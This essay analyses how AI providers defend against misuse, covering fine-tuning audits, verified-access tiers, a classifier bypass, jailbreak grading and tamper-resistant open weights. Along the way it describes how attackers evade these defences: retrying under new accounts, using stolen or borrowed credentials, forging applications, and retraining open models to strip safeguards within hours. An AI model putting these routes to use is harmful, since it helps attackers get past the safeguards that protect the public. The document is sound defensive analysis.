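Suppose a service receives 10,000 training jobs a week, ten of them malicious, and audits them all at the rates Egler and colleagues measured. The auditor catches 56.2 percent of the ten, or about six. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 honest jobs, or about 100. The share of flags that are real is

5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 0.053,

or roughly one in 19. The audit has still been useful, because before it any given job had a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious. But a provider that banned every flagged customer would ban about 18 honest ones for each attacker. If the true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, only one flag in 90 would be real. CANARY's suggested alarm level allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5 percent, which on this service could mean 250 honest jobs a week.

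So a person has to review the flagged jobs. Without a hold, a job that passes the automatic tests goes live within minutes of the audit. Holding flagged jobs for 48 hours gives the reviewer time to confirm the problem. The auditor helps because, for many attacks, it explains what the data is meant to do and provides the harmful answer it obtained, which the reviewer can reproduce.

Each week, the hold delays honest customers' jobs by about 200 days in total. If false alarms fell at random, a company that trains one model a week would expect a hold about once in two years. But they probably don't, and a company whose data resembles one of the awkward benign sets might be held every time.

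About 15 flags arrive each day. If the reviewers can clear only ten, the queue grows by five a day, and after four days a new flag waits the full 48 hours for review. From then on, holds expire before anyone has looked at the job. The provider would have to hire more reviewers, lengthen the hold, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

The hold doesn't stop the four or so malicious jobs that the auditor misses. Extending it to all 10,000 jobs wouldn't help much, because nobody would investigate the extra ones. To catch the missed jobs, the provider depends on monitoring the model's answers once the customer starts using it. Egler and colleagues left that monitoring to later work, and some of the attacks they tested also disguise the answers.

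### Trying again

An attacker who fails can submit another job. If every attempt has the same 56.2 percent chance of detection, independently of the others, the odds change as follows:

| Attempts | At least one gets through | At least one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 68% | 81% |
| 3 | 82% | 92% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

A persistent attacker will almost certainly both succeed and be noticed, so the result depends on what the provider does after the first flag. If a reviewer confirms the flag and the provider can keep that person out for good, the attacker's chance of success stays at 44 percent. If the attacker can return under another name, success takes 2.3 attempts on average. That would cost about $270 at the study's average price, or $120 on a service that doesn't charge for blocked jobs. The holds would add about two and a half days if the attacker waited for each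 result, and possibly nothing if several accounts submitted jobs at once. Identity checks are useful here because they make the second account harder to get than the first.

Independence is a generous assumption, however. The 56.2 percent is an average over eight attacks, some much easier to catch than others. Suppose an auditor always caught four of them and caught each of the other four one time in eight. The average would be the same, but an attacker who used one of the harder four would get through on the first attempt seven times out of eight, while one who kept using an easy attack would never get through.

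The provider can repeat its checks too. If it held a job only when two independent audits both flagged it, 10,000 jobs would produce about three true flags and one false one. But whatever made the first audit flag an honest job would often make the second flag it as well, so false flags would fall by less than this calculation suggests. The provider would also let through about seven of the ten malicious jobs instead of four.

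### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI, whose service Egler and colleagues used, is phasing out fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from everyone else, according to its published timeline. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they were based on. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains one of them on the last permitted day will have little more than a week to use it through the standard service.

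OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A customer who posted the news in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the aim was to save money. The quoted email does not mention misuse, but as a side effect, the closure prevents attackers from opening a new account and training a model with it. They could still use stolen accounts of active customers until January.

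The failed job in the forum log suggests that honest users had been having trouble with this service's checks. Several other users reported the same internal error, including one who described their data as very benign. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer found that a dataset that had passed the safety tests earlier now failed them with identical settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying. That is about as long as the hold in the example above, but nobody was using the time to investigate.

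Other large companies were still selling fine-tuning in May 2026, including Google for its Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude, according to Sawers. Microsoft extended training on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog).

Microsoft requires customers to get approval before they can train a newer model, GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) made this service generally available in May. It uses reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the customer writes out the desired answers and an auditor can read them. Their detection rate may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a way of scoring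 answers instead.

Microsoft also tunes open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, for its customers. A provider can apply every check described here to such a job and refuse to run the tuned model. But a customer it turns away can download the same model and train it with the same file on a rented machine. On these services, a check stops people who need the convenience of having the provider do the training, and may give the provider a record of who tried. The hold adds lead time only for as long as the customer is willing to wait.

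## Restricting stronger capabilities to verified users

Someone reviewing a fine-tuning job can read the data and test the model, but often can't tell why the customer wants it. With capability gating, the provider checks who a customer is and what work they do, and opens its model's more dangerous functions only to those it approves. Everyone else gets a refusal or weaker help.

The idea grew out of "structured access", which Toby Shevlane set out in a 2022 paper of that name. He argued that developers should keep a powerful model on their own computers and let people use it through a controlled interface, instead of giving out the software. A developer who does only this must still set the same limits for everyone, and limits loose enough for honest virologists and security testers to do their work also help criminals.

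In May 2025 Wybitul proposed setting the limits user by user. In his design, a classifier sorts each answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system releases the answer only if the user holds the credential for that category, perhaps a confirmed post at a research institution. This helps against attackers who split a harmful question into mundane ones. For example, a question about which viral surface features human antibodies recognise would count as virology, so someone without the credential would get no answer, however innocent the wording. For borderline answers, the system would reply but keep fuller logs and send the exchange for review. He left open who should issue the credentials and how many honest users the system would block by mistake.

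### One model under two names

Anthropic built a similar gate into Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of one model that the US government restricted in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that watch Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In the company's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for the vetted partners who use Mythos 5.

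The fallback to Opus 4.8 is a mild form of friction, since an honest user who sets off a classifier still gets competent help. An attacker gets the same help, within the limits of Opus 4.8's own safeguards, so the gate protects only the capabilities that the stronger model adds.

Anthropic's stated aim is close to the lead-time condition. The company thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, which let a user work with a model as though it had no safeguards. It wants to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. At launch, outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws, had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

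After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four classes its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
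| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

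Verifying users matters most for the second class, where the same request may come from a penetration tester or an attacker. Some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, also have defensive uses, but Anthropic judged that they help attackers far more than defenders.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that slightly shifts the boundary between blocked and allowed requests then unlocks only requests inside the margin. But the margin also stops people from getting help with harmless requests.

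According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September release can now be used to look for software vulnerabilities, but penetration testing and exploit writing are still handed to an Opus model. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It nevertheless chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and relied on more precise classifiers to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two November releases are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

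In June Anthropic also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to catch attacks that run across many requests, as the 2025 espionage group's did. Anthropic logs each time an employee views the stored data.

### Identity checks and hardware keys

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of its security products under the name Daybreak. It offers two tiers above the standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue is meant for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red access.

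The trust required also rises with the model's strength. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them and relaxes those safeguards only under Red.

An individual applying for Blue must be an adult on a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. OpenAI does not accept a secret stored on a phone or in a password manager. Someone who loses every way of signing in can recover the account with a saved recovery key, but has to wait 48 hours. If a thief starts the recovery, the wait gives the real owner time to notice and object.

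OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to enable the reduced safeguards for particular people or projects, and on newer models the user also has to select them for each request. By selecting them, the user in effect declares that the work is authorised security work, and a reviewer can compare that declaration with what the user asked for. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product.

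### One penetration test, several accounts

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how three levels of access, since renamed, handled the same job. The user first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. On a verified account, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

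The user then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. On the verified account, the model refused and offered a plan for checking systems the user owned. The top tier's model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built the attack, tried it on a local test server and broke in. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less and had not meant it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the access restriction limited what the model would agree to do more than what it was able to do.

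The second request named a target but included no evidence that the target's owner had consented. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for getting the owner's consent, so the last and most important check happens outside the system.

Suppose a small security firm brings a similar job to Anthropic in early December 2026. The firm wants to attack a client's server, with the client's consent. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in force at that time.

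| Access | Result | Time to get it | What Anthropic can see | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, using Fable | An Opus model handles the request | None | The account and the request | Stored traffic, unless the customer is exempt |
| Defense Access | Help confirming that the flaw is real | Target of two days | A verified identity and a description of the work | The application and stored traffic, with the same exception |
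| Red Team Access | Help with the live attack | Target of two weeks, currently longer, plus about a week for client work | Proof of the firm's credentials, and who holds its seats | As above, plus the approval for client work |
| Specialized Access | The same for power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems | No target | The above, and why the lower tier is not enough | As above, plus a review with the US government |

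To get Red Team Access, a small firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. An established firm can submit one item, such as its accreditation. Since the server belongs to a client, the firm also needs separate approval to run a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. The firm may put up to 75 people on Red Team Access, or 25 on Specialized Access. In Anthropic's own console, if the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the access until the firm is back within the limit.

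When an attacker poses as such a firm, these waits add weeks to conversion time but no lead time, unless a reviewer spots the forged credentials. The provider sees the application, but a good forgery doesn't stand out from honest applications. The application does link a name and documents to the account, which help an investigator later.

Once Anthropic has approved an attacker's application, lead time depends on monitoring. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, but an attack as quick as the one-to-four-hour sequence in the 2025 espionage campaign would be over before staff read a flag the next morning, even if the attacker had spent weeks on the application.

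### The Amazon bypass

The bypass that prompted the export directive in June was also an unplanned test of the access restriction. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit, although its classifiers should have intervened.

Anthropic classes the bypass as minor because, by its account, the requests were inside the safety margin, meaning they were routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. Its main evidence is that weaker models produced the same results. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents.

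The comparison is good evidence that attackers could have got these particular results elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what the same technique would have found with Fable 5 on harder software, where a stronger model may find flaws that others miss. Anthropic's conclusion that the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models matters more, but it rests on the company's own reading of evidence it reviewed with Amazon and the government.

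Axios also reports that Anthropic officials told the administration that the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. That goes too far, because the classifiers were supposed to block those requests and didn't, though the margin may have kept the failure away from anything dangerous.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If the rate were exactly 99 percent and attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would meet an average of 99 blocks before the first success, and would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The blocks also help identify attackers, because an account that collects dozens of them in an afternoon stands out. It stands out less if honest users are often blocked too, and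 the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for the increase. The reported block rate applies only to this technique.

The company adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

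### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the dispute in June was that there was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft grades each jailbreak by Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

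| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools already do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
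| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | It is already public |

The last two axes measure how much friction remains. Discoverability covers the work of obtaining the technique, and ease of weaponisation covers the work that follows, so a high score on both means there is little conversion time left. Prompting skill is separate from hacking skill, which comes under capability gain, so a jailbreak that is very hard to reproduce might still let a novice hacker get expert results.

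If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero on this axis.

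Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense for a provider deciding which report to deal with first. But across the industry, once one company releases a model that will do something dangerous, jailbreaks of other companies' models for the same task are rated less severe, even though the danger to victims has not fallen.

The friction scores can also change within an hour. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score soon after the researcher posts it online. Assessors may raise a grade above the calculated level but may not lower it, which limits a company's ability to play down its own failures, though the company can still influence the four scores. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is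 setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night.

### Borrowed accounts and unseen use

Restricting access by identity gives attackers a reason to impersonate verified users, and both companies have concentrated on stolen logins. Under Anthropic's Defense Access, API keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme will not allow them at all. In 2026 a thief used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, which a seven-day expiry would have cut to one week at most. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

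Lending is harder to prevent. An approved tester can hand a colleague the hardware key or type in the colleague's questions. A photo ID and a selfie establish who applied, but not who is using the account six months later. The identity check can also fail. OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. The faulty check had presumably let some people through.

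Approved users may also keep their accounts but start using them for something else. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, partly because it considers the risk of repurposing higher there. The company also weighs whether someone could compel an applicant to share its access. Staff have to make these predictions when an organisation applies. Export officials made the same kind of prediction about McDonnell Douglas's machine tools, but they could not watch the machines at work. Anthropic can watch its model's traffic, but it needs something to compare the traffic with. It asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. If the teams also had to list those systems,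 a monitor could flag requests aimed at any others.

That depends on the provider being able to see how its models are used, which it sometimes can't. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies rent AI models, does not yet let people at Anthropic review automated safety flags. Anthropic therefore keeps its verified tiers off Bedrock, except for organisations exempt from data retention. The exception is odd, because the company has agreed not to keep those organisations' traffic.

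In the longer term, Anthropic plans to have large customers store the monitoring data on cloud infrastructure they control. Automated checks will continue, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. TechSpot describes this as a shift from the company's earlier position that it had to retain data for certain advanced models. Many businesses have good reasons to want the change, including confidentiality, but a customer who repurposes the model would hold the evidence of having done so. The logs are an audit trail only if the customer can't alter them undetected. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, which leaves investigators little to review after an attack.

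Anthropic has also begun to offer the stronger model's results without giving users direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer the model directly. The company's scanning product runs Mythos 5 on the customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, so a thief who took over the account couldn't ask the model for an exploit. But Anthropic acknowledges that a description of a flaw, or a patch for it, can help a skilled attacker write the exploit by hand. That takes longer than asking the model, but the provider can't see the work.

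## Building resistance to retraining into open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer check who uses the model, log what they do or cut them off. The only friction left is the work of changing the model, which depends on how much computing power that takes and on any resistance the developer built into the weights before release.

Retraining an ordinary open model to remove its safeguards takes little work. Each retraining step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. One explanation, which the paper quotes from earlier research, is that late training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training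 brings them back.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. They have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, so that an attacker has to teach a model that knowledge instead of uncovering it.

### Rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attackers. The model must already have some safeguard, but it need not be robust. In each round, a simulated attacker retrains the model on harmful material for 64 steps. The method then measures how much dangerous ability came back and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The knowledge experiments used 750 rounds.

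In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. The penalty L₁ is low when the attack has failed, and the penalty L₂ is low when the unattacked model still does ordinary work well. The two λs set how much each penalty counts.

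How well the defence works depends heavily on the choice of L₁. When L₁ was chosen to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to block only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding uncertainty worked better. The attacked model then spread its guesses widely over the possible next words, and the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

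The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and tested it against up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Subject | Dangerous-subject score, no safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
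|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the attacked model's performance close to guessing in chemistry and cybersecurity, but lowered its general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. That is a large loss for a developer whose users can download a competitor's model instead. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Its protection was also uneven against attacks that trained only a small add-on to the model.

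A related defence, SEAM, is meant to make harmful retraining damage the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) suggests that honest users would lose little. In its tests, the defended model averaged 50.8 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 51.6 percent for the original, and could be fine-tuned for harmless tasks about as well. But self-destruction is a weak deterrent, because an attacker who ruins one copy can go back to the downloaded file and try again with different settings, having lost only computing time.

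### Nine attacks on 21 models

Designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred, according to a review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026). Hossain and colleagues built a common test and ran it on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights.

The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Six retrain the model on harmful material, two retrain it on harmless material, as an ordinary user might, and one disturbs its internal state while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. They limited the drop because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers. They scored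 harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful retraining with the style of a jailbreak prompt, was the most damaging attack on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Plain retraining on harmful examples averaged 0.82, and a version that uses less compute by training only an add-on averaged 0.81, so attackers gain little by using a more sophisticated method. Even harmless retraining raised the scores.

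The ranking of models gives a cautious developer little guidance. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Chat models were somewhat more resistant than their base models in the Qwen3 family, but slightly less resistant in the Llama 3 family. Mistral-7B-Instruct was among the worst after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

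Five of the 21 models had special defences. The TAR version did best, with a worst case 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that gap, and wrong answers for the rest. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences, including TAR but not SEAM, to three base models. None held up against all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

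Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 steps and data with only 2 percent harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. No configuration of Booster or of a TAR variant brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the attack. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes on carelessly collected data, but it would barely slow someone trying to remove it.

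### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these scores measure a model's willingness to answer. A model that never learned a subject cannot provide knowledge of it, even after its refusals are removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on subjects close to biological weapons and flagged any document containing two or more of them. The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored some. Even when the model reviewed flagged documents from both phases, filtering added less than 1 percent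 to the computation needed for training.

The strictly filtered model scored about 35 percent on a hard set of multiple-choice questions about the removed subjects, compared with 43 percent for an unfiltered model. When the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the strictly filtered model scored 24 percent, which is no better than guessing, and the unfiltered model scored 36 percent. On general tests, the strictly filtered model averaged 55.5 percent and the unfiltered model 56.1 percent, while a mildly filtered model scored slightly higher than both. TAR reduced general performance far more than filtering did.

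The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects. They went through the set twice, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a late-stage method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

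Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone able to find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is fair for a single abstract, but less reassuring for a model that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

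The method may also work against only some dangers. The paper suggests that it probably works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to comply. Hacking probably falls in between. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 relied mostly on ordinary programming and common security tools, which a developer could hardly filter out of a coding assistant.

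The researchers also trained the model on false biology, hoping to disrupt an attacker's later efforts. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores on the dangerous subjects.

### Nine hours on one chip

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of work, but it becomes less impressive in hours. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the longest attack on the filtered models needed about

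6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

A modern AI chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. That speed is realistic because the chips in O'Brien and colleagues' original training runs ran at almost exactly that rate, based on their reported efficiency figures and excluding calculations repeated to save memory.

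Their record of the attacks, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, supports the same conclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat this as the total for four attack runs and estimate that one run retraining all the weights takes close to ten chip-hours, or $50. If each run instead took 17 hours, an attack would use 34 chip-hours, still less than a day on two chips.

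Training the model originally took about 15,600 chip-hours, roughly 1,800 times as long as the nine-hour attack. Filtering makes the attacker repeat only a very small part of that work. The developer withheld the dangerous knowledge, but the released model already has the command of language and science that makes that knowledge quick to learn.

The nine hours leave out most of what an attacker would have to do, and the largest omission is probably preparing the data. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of scientific papers. The hard part of building it was knowing which papers to choose, and the people who did so spent more than $200,000 on it, its companion collections and test questions. They suggest that good retraining data could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless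 substitute. However, nobody has measured how good the data must be.

The attacker also needs enough skill to run the training, and some attempts will fail. Suppose it took 40 full-length runs to find settings that work, as many as Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack. Those runs would take about 360 chip-hours, or 45 hours on a machine with eight chips, and would cost $1,800 at $5 per chip-hour. Skill is a real barrier for a beginner, but a longer attack doesn't require more of it. As O'Brien and colleagues concede, anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at very little extra cost.

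Finally, the testing stopped at 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues treat that as the point by which the model had recovered, but it isn't a breaking point. The nine hours are neither a minimum nor a maximum. Fully restoring the missing knowledge may take longer, but it is equally possible that a cleverer attack would take much less time, since a test of this kind shows only that particular attacks failed.

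### Does size help?

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading open ones, but for refusals, resistance apparently doesn't grow with size. Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter search on two larger models. After harmful retraining of a small add-on, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version.

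The later filtering studies all used models smaller than 6.9 billion weights, but several trained a range of sizes to look for a trend. These found that filtering removes more capability as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights.

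The 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned about medicine from the filtered data. It does not measure how quickly an attacker could teach the model medicine, so it should not be read as resistance to retraining.

The evidence conflicts on how fast an attacker can reverse the filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. Maiwald's team removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights, then retrained the models on what they had removed. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict virus proteins took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79.

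Developers of protein models already rely on filtering. For example, the training data of two well-known open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, leaves out many viral sequences. But protein models are more worrying than language models in one respect, because most of the relevant sequences are public, so the cost of data is much less likely to hold up someone retraining them.

A developer can do more than filter training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. On a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions. The factor was three for their smallest model and grew with model size. But retraining the billion-weight model still took only 2.09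 million tokens, about a hundredth of a percent of the tokens used in its original training.

Roland and colleagues took another approach, which could suit a company that sells one version of a model and publishes another. They trained a general core alongside separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. The company could keep the virology module for approved customers and delete it from the published copy. With the modules removed, the model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. However, the researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens, and they expected an attacker with more data to recover part of what was removed.

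The conversions of the measured efforts below assume the same 400 trillion operations a second, except for the protein figure, which is the researchers' own estimate and assumes a slightly slower chip.

| Study | Model | Retraining | Time on one chip | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | Under 2 seconds | Matched the unfiltered model on medical text |
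| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | About half a minute | The same |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights, proteins | Up to 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations | 12–20 hours | Matched the unfiltered model on virus proteins |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 300 million tokens | About 9 hours | The most they tested |

The rows measure different abilities, so they don't form a trend. Matching a model's predictions of medical text is probably much easier than answering hard questions about virology, which may explain why the first two times are so short.

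Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same 300 million tokens would take about 88 hours on one chip, or 11 hours on eight. This assumes that the larger model needs the same amount of text, but the studies' findings conflict on that point.

### Delay that nobody sees

Increasing the retraining time from nine hours to 900, or about five weeks, would add no lead time, because the attacker works on a private machine and the whole delay comes before the first step that others could notice. If the first sign of trouble is a victim's complaint a week after the model is ready, the lead time is minus seven days whether the retraining took nine hours or 900.

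A very long delay would still have some value, because everyone knows when a model was published and can start preparing that day. But the model would have to resist retraining for months, and the best-tested defence has lasted only hours. The delay would also end as soon as the first group posted its retrained model.

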